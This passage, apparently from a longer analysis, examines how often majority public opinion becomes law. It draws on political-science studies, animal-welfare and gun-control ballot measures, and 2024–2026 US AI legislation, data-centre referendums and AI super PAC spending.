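But none of those pause questions mentioned what people might lose. In a real campaign, opponents would talk about delayed medical treatments, falling pension funds, lost construction jobs and China. The AI industry could also spend far more than Sonoma's farmers did. People who now think they would lose nothing from a pause might then change their minds, just as support for banning slaughterhouses fell when the question mentioned giving up meat.

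The animal votes also suggest that rules for AI would do better with voters than a halt. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll found the same pattern, with voters preferring required safety standards to a temporary ban by about three to one. Like cage bans, safety standards let people keep the product but require producers to make it in a more acceptable way. A ban on superintelligence is harder to compare with the animal measures, because nobody would have to give up a product they already use, but companies and their investors have invested heavily in building it.

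Rights for machines are closer to the slaughterhouse case. About half of US adults use chatbots, and a chatbot that could feel might have the right to refuse work or not be deleted. Those rights would directly burden users, but the AIMS statements about respect and welfare standards don't mention any such burden. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, could sincerely agree that a sentient AI deserves respect and still be annoyed if it declined to draft her letters.

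In 2026, 51% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported welfare standards for sentient AIs. If a more detailed question reduced this in the same proportion as support for banning slaughterhouses, from 47% to 19% of those taking a side, the result would be

51 × (19 ÷ 47) = 21%

This only illustrates how large the drop could be. Welfare standards are milder than closing every slaughterhouse, and the cage bans suggest that protections that still let people use the machines could keep much more of their support. Users might also lose very little if companies could build a chatbot that did the same work without feeling anything. Meat-eaters show some willingness to switch on similar terms. In the 2017 survey, 56% of those with an opinion said they would prefer to eat more plant-based substitutes and less animal food if the price were the same.

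Believing that a being can suffer is not enough to make people protect it when that means giving something up. In the same survey, 87% of those with an opinion agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet nearly all Americans went on eating them. If most people came to believe that chatbots could feel, they might well outlaw pointless cruelty to them, but the animal case gives little reason to expect people to stop using chatbots.

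## How often does majority opinion become law?

People in Denver and Sonoma County voted directly on measures about slaughterhouses and large farms, but usually a legislature decides. Estimates of how often American legislatures do what most people want vary with the counting method, but most fall between half and two-thirds of the time.

### Two ways of counting

Congruence means that the law matches what the majority wants at a given time. Policy responsiveness is how much policy changes after public opinion changes. A government can achieve one without the other. If support for legal fireworks rises from 20% to 40% and a state lifts its ban, the state has responded to public opinion, but its law no longer matches what most residents want.

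In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) collected American survey questions that pollsters had repeated between 1935 and 1979, picked out those on which opinion had shifted, and checked what the government did next. *Polling and Democracy* (Newport, Shapiro and colleagues, 2013), a review for the pollsters' association AAPOR, reports that policy had moved the same way as opinion within a year in 66% of well over 200 cases. Policy matched opinion more often when the shift was large or people cared about the issue. The 66% leaves out cases in which policy stayed the same, so it overstates how often a change of opinion produced a new law.

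Large shifts in public opinion are also rare. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found that opinion moved by less than 6 points on 58% of 1,128 repeated questions. Only 13% of the significant changes were 20 points or more. Opinion moved before policy more often than after it, which suggests that the public was influencing the government. But the order of events can't rule out a common cause, such as a war that changes both, and Page and Shapiro warned against concluding that American politics is responsive throughout.

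The political scientist Alan Monroe compared majority opinion on more than 200 proposed policy changes with what the federal government did, and found that the two matched in 64% of cases. Newport and colleagues report that when he repeated the exercise, the figure had dropped to 55% by the early 1990s and 53% by the end of that decade.

In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips used national surveys to estimate how many people in each US state supported each of 39 policies, then compared the estimates with state law. The law matched majority opinion about half the time. *Responding to whom?*, which summarises their study, cites a similar one in Europe that found a match 63% of the time.

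Lax and Phillips also found that a state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it. Both results can be true. Suppose every state adopts a policy once 65% of its residents support it, and not before. Opinion would predict the law perfectly, yet every state with support between 50% and 65% would lack a policy that most of its residents wanted.

A match half the time is what a legislature would achieve by tossing a coin, which makes these results sound worse than they are. Legislatures differ from coins in that they mostly do nothing. Suppose pollsters ask about 100 proposed laws and most people favour 60 of them. The legislature passes 20 of the popular proposals and 5 of the unpopular ones. It has matched the majority on

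20 + 35 = 55

of the 100, about the same as in Monroe's later studies. Two-thirds of the popular proposals failed, but so did seven in eight of the unpopular ones. Public support more than doubled a proposal's chances, from 1 in 8 to 1 in 3. Anyone who took the 55% as the chance that a popular proposal would pass would be far too optimistic.

Polls can also misjudge what the majority wants. Matsusaka (2024) avoided this problem by studying 32 laws in nine states that opponents had forced onto the ballot after the legislature passed them. Voters and legislators had voted on the same laws, so he could compare 4,094 legislators' votes with the majority in each district. Matsusaka (2025) reports that legislators sided with that majority 66% of the time. The figure may not hold for routine legislation, because opponents disliked these laws enough to collect thousands of signatures against them.

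### Whose opinion counts?

In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, the same Page as in the 1983 study, asked whether policy follows the average citizen or the rich. They used survey questions on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, as The Journalist's Resource describes. For each proposed change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people near the top, and recorded which interest groups were for or against it. They checked whether the government adopted the change within four years, then calculated how well each group's position predicted the outcome with the others' positions held constant.

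"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014) concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence on US government policy, while average citizens had "little or no independent influence". Many newspapers reported this as proof that America is an oligarchy.

The word "independent" matters because rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things. Winship notes in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* that the correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.78 across the questions. When two groups nearly always agree, a statistical model has little data for separating their influence on the government. Bashir (2015) ran simulations of the Gilens and Page test and found that it tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

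In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took the simpler approach of counting cases. Rich and middle-income majorities agreed on more than 90% of the 1,779 questions, leaving at most about 178 disagreements. The rich got their way in 53% of those. With 178 cases, the margin of error is about 7 points, so 53% can't be distinguished from an even split.

Differences in the level of support may not matter much either. Suppose 80% of the rich and 70% of the middle class favour one policy, while 40% and 30% favour another. Support is 10 points higher among the rich for both, but a government that followed either group would adopt the first policy and not the second. Enns shows in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

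These replies weaken the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but they don't prove that ordinary people have much. If politicians listened only to the rich, the middle class would still get most of what it wanted, because the two groups usually agree. Newport and colleagues accept that some or even most of the link between public opinion and policy might arise this way. For a forecaster, which group politicians follow matters mainly when the two disagree, and a poll that reports only the national total doesn't show whether they do.

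In the Gilens and Page data, proposals with narrow majority support passed about 30% of the time, and proposals that 80% of the public favoured passed only about 43% of the time. Rich people usually favoured the same proposals, so their influence can't be the main reason so many failed.

### The public as a thermostat

High support for government action can also be a result of the government having done very little. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people judge policy as a thermostat judges a room. A thermostat calls for heat when the room is colder than its setting and stops once the room has warmed up. In the same way, people call for more of a policy when they have less than they want:

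demand for more = preferred level − actual level

Suppose a town is deciding how often to inspect its restaurants. Out of every 100 residents, 10 want one inspection a year, 20 want two, 30 want three, 25 want four and 15 want five. A pollster asks whether there should be more inspections, fewer, or about the same number as now.

| Inspections a year now | Want more | Want the same | Want fewer |
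|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 25% | 60% |

When the town goes from one inspection to three, the share wanting more falls from 90% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind about the right number. On average residents want 3.15 inspections, so the gap between that average and the actual number falls from 2.15 to 0.15.

In the other half of the model, politicians supply more when the public wants more and cut back when it wants less. A council that followed the majority would raise the number of inspections to two, then to three, and stop there because only 40% want a fourth.

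Real opinion moves less neatly, because many people never hear that the policy has changed, and an outbreak of food poisoning could raise the number of inspections they want. Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) tested the model on government spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to Newport and colleagues' summary, governments did respond to publics that wanted more or less spending, especially on issues people cared about, and the worst failures were in American spending on crime and foreign aid. In *How does the public move right when policy moves left?*, Soroka tells Grossmann that the public reacted sensibly to what the government had done in cases such as defence spending and the tax cuts under President George W. Bush.

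A pollster who finds that 90% of a town wants more inspections has learned little about how many inspections people want. Support for more might fall sharply after one modest reform. Campaigners may then think the public has turned against them, when people simply have as many inspections as they wanted.

The model works best for questions about "more" or "less". If a pollster asks whether every restaurant should have an inspection before it opens, people can go on saying yes after the town adopts the rule. The model also assumes that the public notices policy changes. On a subject the public doesn't follow, demand for more could stay high for years after the government had met it.

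### What improves a proposal's chances

Salience, or an issue's importance to people, has the most consistent support in this research. Page and Shapiro found a closer link between opinion and policy on salient issues, and so did Monroe. Lax and Phillips found the same when they compared issues across the states. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* followed seven health and immigration policies over time and found that states were more likely to bring a law into line with opinion when the majority was large. It is riskier for a politician to ignore 80% of voters on a subject they care about than 55% on a subject they have forgotten.

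Business tends to get its way on issues the public isn't following. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide who controls large companies, but they are technical and few voters follow them. Legislators gain nothing at the next election by mastering them, while the managers of large companies know them thoroughly and have strong views. So legislators defer to the managers, who get most of what they want through expertise and lobbying, which Culpepper thinks matter more than campaign donations. Managers have a harder time on executive pay, because anyone can be angry about it.

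Takeover law in four countries is limited evidence for such a broad rule, but other evidence supports it. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. That seems to conflict with Gilens and Page, who found business groups influential. The likely explanation is that an issue big enough to unite all of American business usually makes the news. A single industry asking for a change to an obscure rule is much more likely to succeed.

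An issue can also become salient suddenly. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee told Grossmann (2026) that scandals often mobilise the public against big companies, as happened after the financial crisis. But ten years after his book on quiet politics, Culpepper (2021) judged in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that it was alive and well in a much noisier period.

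The effect of clear differences between the parties is less certain. In theory they help, because voters can pick the party that agrees with them. Page and Shapiro say this works only if the parties offer a real choice, voters notice it, and the winner keeps its promise. Even then, voters choose between whole platforms, so they can elect a party they prefer on taxes and get a policy they dislike on another issue. Monroe linked some of the cases where policy matched majority opinion to parties carrying out their platforms. But clear differences can also block a bill that needs votes from both parties.

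That depends on the number of veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a bill. An American federal bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then past the president. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If a bill had an 80% chance at each of five stages, and the chances were independent, its overall chance would be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

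Supporters of a bill have to win at every stage, but an organised opponent can block it by winning at just one. This helps explain why individual legislators match their voters' opinions more often than laws do.

In some states, voters can bypass the legislature by collecting signatures and putting a law to a vote. In *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka compared ten policies with majority opinion in all 50 states. The law matched majority opinion 59% of the time, and the rate was about 17 to 19 percent higher in states that allowed such initiatives. Those states might have been more responsive anyway, since many are in the West and have a long tradition of distrusting party machines. But initiatives could plausibly have an effect even where nobody uses them, because legislators who know voters can overrule them have a reason to act first.

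### Background checks for gun buyers

US federal law requires a background check on anyone who buys a gun from a licensed dealer, but not on someone who buys from an unlicensed seller online or at a gun show, as the gun-control group Giffords explains in *Americans Want Stronger Gun Laws*. Extending the checks to these sales is one of the most popular proposals in American politics. Gallup found 86% in favour in October 2015, and Stanford Public Pulse, which reviews polls from many firms, puts support at roughly nine in ten. Support is lower for broad restrictions on owning guns. Boise State Public Radio (2021) reports Pew figures showing that 72% of gun owners and 87% of everyone else back the checks.

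Congress came closest to requiring background checks on more private gun sales in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Public attention to the issue was about as high as it ever gets. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, six votes short of the 60 needed. The House passed similar bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them.

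The parties differ clearly on guns, but neither has usually had 60 senators, so the result has mostly been deadlock. The opposition is also organised. The National Rifle Association (NRA) has members who will write to a senator and vote on this one issue, while many of the 86% probably say yes to a pollster and don't think about it again. Senators care about how salient the issue is to each side, which a national average can hide.

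The United States has no national ballot initiative, but some states have one. *Gun control measures expected to win in four U.S. states* (Ax, 2016) reports that 18 states and Washington, D.C. already had expanded background checks on gun sales by November 2016. Maine and Nevada voted that month on whether to adopt them. Polls suggested that both measures would pass, and supporters had far more money. In Nevada, the campaign group Everytown had spent $14 million and the NRA $4.8 million, according to *Here's what the 2016 election could mean for gun control* (The Week, 2016).

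Nevada's background-check measure passed by less than one percentage point. Maine's lost by 3.6 points, with about 48% voting for it. NRA-ILA's *“Universal” Background Checks Aren’t as Universally Popular* (2019), from the NRA's lobbying arm, points out that the Maine campaign outspent its opponents by more than five to one, and argues that polls greatly exaggerate support for the checks.

The gap between 86% and 48% is partly a matter of place, since Maine and Nevada have a lot of gun owners. But that can't be the whole explanation. If poll answers had turned straight into votes, an electorate made up *entirely* of gun owners would have given the measure about 72%. (Pew's figure is from a later year, and Maine's owners may be unlike the rest of the country's.)

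People probably support a general idea more readily than a specific law, which would explain the rest of the gap. Pollsters asked about checks on buyers, but JURIST's *California, Nevada, Washington voters approve gun control measures* (2016) reports that Nevada's measure would have required an unlicensed person who wanted to "transfer or sell" a gun to go to a licensed dealer. A voter could wonder whether that covered lending a rifle to a friend. Opponents said that the law would burden honest people while criminals ignored it. Support for banning slaughterhouses also fell once people heard what a ban would involve.

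The NRA's argument still goes too far. A measure that gets about half the vote in two states with many gun owners is not unpopular, and on the same day 62.7% of California voters approved a proposition that introduced checks for buying ammunition. Support for background checks seems real but much weaker than the 86% figure suggests, at least in places where guns are common.

Nevada voters approved a measure requiring background checks on private gun sales, but its drafters had unintentionally let the FBI block it by relying on the bureau to run the checks. The FBI declined, and the state's attorney general said that the law couldn't take effect. Private sales continued without checks until the legislature rewrote the law in 2019.

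### What to check for a law on AI

These are the conditions to look for when a proposal on AI has majority support:

- Voters name AI among their most important issues without prompting, and supporters of the proposal care about it at least as much as opponents do.
- Support stays well above 60% when the question describes the actual bill, mentions what people would lose, and gives the opponents' best argument.
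- Rich and middle-income people both favour it.
- The parties have taken different positions in public, and the party that supports the bill has enough votes to pass it alone. Failing that, enough members of both parties support it.
- The companies it would affect are divided, or the public is watching closely enough that legislators can't simply defer to them.
- Its sponsors can count the votes they need at every stage, including 60 in the US Senate, and no agency or court can easily block it afterwards.
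- If the legislature won't act, the state allows citizens to put a law on the ballot.
- Demand for more regulation holds up after the first laws pass.

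## What has happened when opinion on AI reached legislatures and ballots?

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill that most Californians seemed to support. Exactly a year later he signed a weaker one. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed, going from 51% to 50% in Pew's yearly surveys, so a shift in public opinion can't explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

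### California and New York

The first bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to keep a way to shut a model down, pay for outside audits, and check whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as an attack on the power grid. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm. Both houses passed the bill by large margins.

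Groups on each side had polled Californians about it, with very different descriptions.

| Who paid for the poll (2024) | What respondents read about SB 1047 | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, for the bill | Companies would have to run safety tests, and would be liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, against it | A new state agency would control AI development, small start-ups could face billions in fines, and jobs might leave the state | 28% | 46% | 26% |

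The institute's question left out the costs, and the Chamber's left out the reason for the bill. The Chamber's was the more misleading of the two, since few small start-ups spend $100 million training a model. But it does suggest how opinion might have looked after a well-funded campaign against the bill, and the institute's 59% probably shows the most favourable side of what was then a little-known proposal. (Later polls by the institute went as high as 70%.)

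Newsom said the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed it, as had several Democrats in Congress. Nobody can tell how much his stated objections and this opposition each influenced him. He had little to fear from voters, because few people choose a governor based on AI policy and term limits barred him from a third term.

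In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which State Senator Scott Wiener had written, like the bill Newsom vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. It left out the earlier bill's outside audits and special liability for catastrophes. Newsom had appointed a panel of experts after the veto, and the new bill followed their advice. Anthropic endorsed it, so the companies were no longer united in opposition. These changes explain Newsom's signature much better than the polls do, though steady public support probably gave Wiener a reason to try again.

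New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the bill's supporters publicised a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The legislature's version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The final version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

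Most people wanted AI safety rules, and both states now have some, so a count of matches between opinion and law would score both as successes. But public opinion can't have determined how strict the rules would be, because hardly anyone outside the industry and the campaign groups followed the bargaining. Business tends to do well when so few people are paying attention, as Culpepper found for takeover law.

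### Ninety-nine to one

Congress has spent more effort on whether states may regulate AI than on regulating it. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the clause, found voters against it by about three to one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

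This vote matched public opinion more closely than any other vote on AI, but senators were less united than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he was sure to lose. The moratorium also had powerful opponents besides the public. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing their states' powers, as had 40 state attorneys general, child-safety groups and Tennessee's music industry, which wanted to keep a state law against cloning singers' voices.

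Veto points also worked in the majority's favour this time, because it was the moratorium's opponents who needed to win only once.

After that victory, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar clause in that year's defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but it can make them expensive to enforce, and it doesn't need Congress's approval. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes the order as the start of one last push to override the states.

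Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* calls the order an explicit challenge to "the will of voters across blue and red states". The essay is probably right about the direction of opinion, given the polling on the moratorium. But it treats state laws as a record of what voters want, and laws match majority opinion only somewhat more than half the time.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the main federal proposal, a draft that would set safety rules and override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan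 AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risk, submit to independent audits, report safety incidents and keep assessing whether their models could cause a catastrophe. The requirements would grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also block state laws on AI development for three years, presumably including parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

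In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to move forward. Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would end America's lead over China. Several Republican senators said they hardly discussed the subject at their weekly policy lunch.

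Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that there was essentially no chance left of Congress acting before the midterms. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, including one with audit and incident-reporting rules like the FRONTIER Act's, but that none had reached the House floor.

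In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 77% of Republican voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The obstacle was the party's leaders, who disagreed and controlled what came to a vote. They risked little by opposing their voters, because hardly any Republicans would have switched parties over AI.

Roll Call reports that the override clause also made the bill unpopular with certain Democrats and AI safety advocates, who were natural supporters. Quinnipiac found 86% support for standards but didn't ask voters whether they would accept weaker federal standards in exchange for suspending their state's own. Support might be much lower if it did.

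*When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, is more hopeful. It argues that the public often supports a policy years before politicians adopt it, and gives marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. But the last two also show that majority support can last for decades without producing a law, since Americans have long favoured both in polls and still have neither term limits for Congress nor universal health insurance.

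### Forty of forty-one

The House had done nothing about the risk of human extinction, but it did pass one bill related to AI that September. The bill would make state regulators consider whether utilities should charge data centres the full cost of the new power they need. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) calls the electricity measure before Congress "relatively toothless", but also the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election.

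Voters went much further seven weeks later, on 3 November 2026, when they went against the industry on 40 of 41 local data centre measures in ten states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. CNBC gives the same total, and Bloomberg also found only one town in favour, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Some outlets published lower counts, such as "more than 30".

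The table gives some examples. The Illinois percentages come from local reports that Miller (2026) collected in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*. The Florida result comes from a Semafor report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *A generative election*.

| Place | What was on the ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joliet, Illinois | Should the city council approve AI data centres? (advisory) | Nearly 80% no |
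| Chouteau Township, Illinois | Do you support future data centre development? | 83% no |
| Granite City, Nameoki and Venice townships, Illinois | The same question | At least 74% no |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centres using more than 25 megawatts | Passed |
| Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centres outright | Passed |
| Edgewater, Florida | Write a ban into the city's charter | Passed |
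| One community in Wisconsin | Require voters' approval for any development over $450 million | Passed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Add extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centres | Failed |

Here the polls were a good guide. Among those taking a side in Quinnipiac's September poll, opposition to an AI data centre in their own community was

72 ÷ (72 + 21) = 77%

which is very close to the votes in Illinois. Polls on slaughterhouses and background checks had come nowhere near the results in Denver and Maine.

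The poll matched the town votes partly by luck, because the towns that voted were not a random sample. Some were responding to a particular project, and places where nobody minded data centres had less reason to hold a vote. Even so, the result fits what happened with cage bans. The pollster had asked about something close to what was on the ballot, and voters had little to lose by voting in line with their answers.

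Not all 40 results are binding. Joliet's vote is advisory, so the council can ignore it, and the Wisconsin measure lets residents block a project without banning anything in advance. An advisory vote also has no consequences for voters if they turn out to be wrong, which makes it a little more like a poll.

### Why data centres and not loss of control?

The voters' reasons were mostly local. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, large sites, noise from cooling systems and strain on the grid. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) mentions anger over utility costs and pollution. Voters might also have rejected a giant warehouse that used as much power. The Wisconsin and North Dakota measures also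 covered other large developments, so they are especially weak evidence of opinion on AI.

A data centre is also visible, and a campaign leaflet can show the field where a company wants to build one. But a voter who fears loss of control over AI has to trust experts who disagree with each other.

Voters could also decide on a local ban themselves. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper who has never contacted a politician about AI, would only have to mark one more box on a ballot she was already filling in. No committee chairman, filibuster or presidential veto could block the ban. Voters can't stop superintelligence this way, because the United States holds no national referendums and a town can do little about a model trained 2,000 miles away.

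Supporters of a local ban give up very little. Residents of Piqua can still use chatbots that run on computers elsewhere. Denver residents could also have bought meat from elsewhere under the proposed slaughterhouse ban, but that measure lost heavily. The difference may be that Denver's measure would have closed a working plant, while most of the data centre measures concerned buildings that didn't exist yet. Trapnell notes that data centres bring jobs, investment and property tax, so towns do lose something by banning them. But when a data centre hasn't been built, opponents of a ban can't show voters the workers who would lose their jobs.

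In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres anywhere in the state. A statewide ban is a bigger step than keeping one data centre out of Sunbury, and no state has yet put one to a vote. Companies would have far more reason to fight a statewide ban, so the poll is a less reliable guide to how people would vote than the local results are.

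The votes may slow AI down even if few people cast them for that purpose. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. This was a forecast, and companies can often build elsewhere. If it came true, worries about water and electricity bills would have done more to restrain AI than fear of extinction has.

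### What $72 million bought

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that those focused on AI spent $72.3 million in the 2026 elections. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

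AI companies or their leaders helped fund both of the largest networks. Leading the Future, which wants one light national law in place of state rules, drew on the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and on Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has backing from Anthropic and its staff. (Anthropic says that its own donations, which went to an affiliated non-profit, can't be spent on elections.)

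Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. In South Carolina it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. It would be easy to conclude that voters had punished the industry, but the results for Public First suggest a simpler explanation. Gage names nine of its candidates:

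| Candidates backed by Public First | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans | 1 | 4 |

All nine candidates had the same backer, with the same aims on AI, and a candidate's party correctly predicts eight of the nine results. Democrats did extremely well everywhere that night, and Stan reports that most Republicans supported by either side of the AI fight lost.

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against ten politicians they considered too close to the industry, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. The groups' separate target lists add up to 11 because both included Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

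The advertising is another reason not to treat these races as a referendum on AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the two large networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. If a super PAC funded by an AI fortune runs an advertisement about border security and its candidate loses, the loss may have nothing to do with the public's view of AI. The smaller groups did campaign on AI.

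The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, so party could not explain the result. Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear win for the industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the race accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries, slightly less than Stan's figures add up to. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this to the companies keeping out of sight once they realised how unpopular AI had become.

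That seems likely. If so, public opinion made the industry's support less useful to candidates before anyone voted, whether or not it changed many votes.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

On the morning after the election, Hashim wrote that AI had not decided people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call this an uncontroversial early verdict. Hashim's view is consistent with AI's low rank among voters' top issues, but less consistent with NBC's exit poll, in which most voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor.

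The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Democratic campaigns evidently thought the issue would win votes. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising spending, ahead of crime. The party's messaging guidance mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. Semafor, as quoted by Merchant, reports that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

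Much of this advertising seems to have been about money. Democrats had already seen the approach work in 2025, when Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governor's race after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. A voter angry about her electricity bill might have chosen Spanberger without having any opinion on AI. So AI could have helped Democrats by giving them something to blame for high prices, without winning over anyone who wasn't already worried about them. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) similarly argue that AI touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

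Hashim mainly argues that the election still made strong AI legislation much more likely. He expected the Democrats to have up to 56 senators and 261 members of the House. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Republicans might be more willing to defy Trump after such a heavy defeat. He suspects that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, will pass in the first months of 2027.

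Trump would still have to sign it. If he refused, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Hashim's numbers, they would have to win over 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, which is much harder than winning over four senators. Hashim argues that the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, but admits that nothing is certain with him. Irwin and colleagues also see trouble within the winning party, because the Democrats who won are of many types and have little consensus on what to pass.

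If a strong law passes in 2027, Hashim's account suggests that the larger cause would be an election decided mainly by other issues. Public opinion on AI would have contributed by shaping what the winners did with their majority.

### What lawmakers think voters want

Public opinion can influence legislators only through what they believe about it. In the April 2026 Punchbowl News survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI to be among voters' top three issues (7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff). Staff who don't expect AI to be a top issue for voters would see little political risk in leaving an AI bill in committee, even if most people supported it.

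Some legislators now interpret the public differently. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed limits on AI in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, so she has an obvious reason to read the result this way, and there is little evidence outside the data centre measures that people voted for AI rules. But if enough of her colleagues believe they did, they will act on that belief, which can produce a law even if it is exaggerated.

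Local politicians had come to support AI regulation before most of these events. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it.

| Thinks AI should be regulated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All local officials | 56% | 74% |
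| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Chance could explain a change of about 6 points in samples of this size, so the rise of 18 points is real unless the two groups of officials differed in some other way. The survey measured officials' own views, not what they thought their voters wanted. It suggests that politicians' personal dislike of regulation isn't the main reason for the shortage of laws, at least at the local level. Hatz and colleagues point instead to a lack of consensus in Congress.

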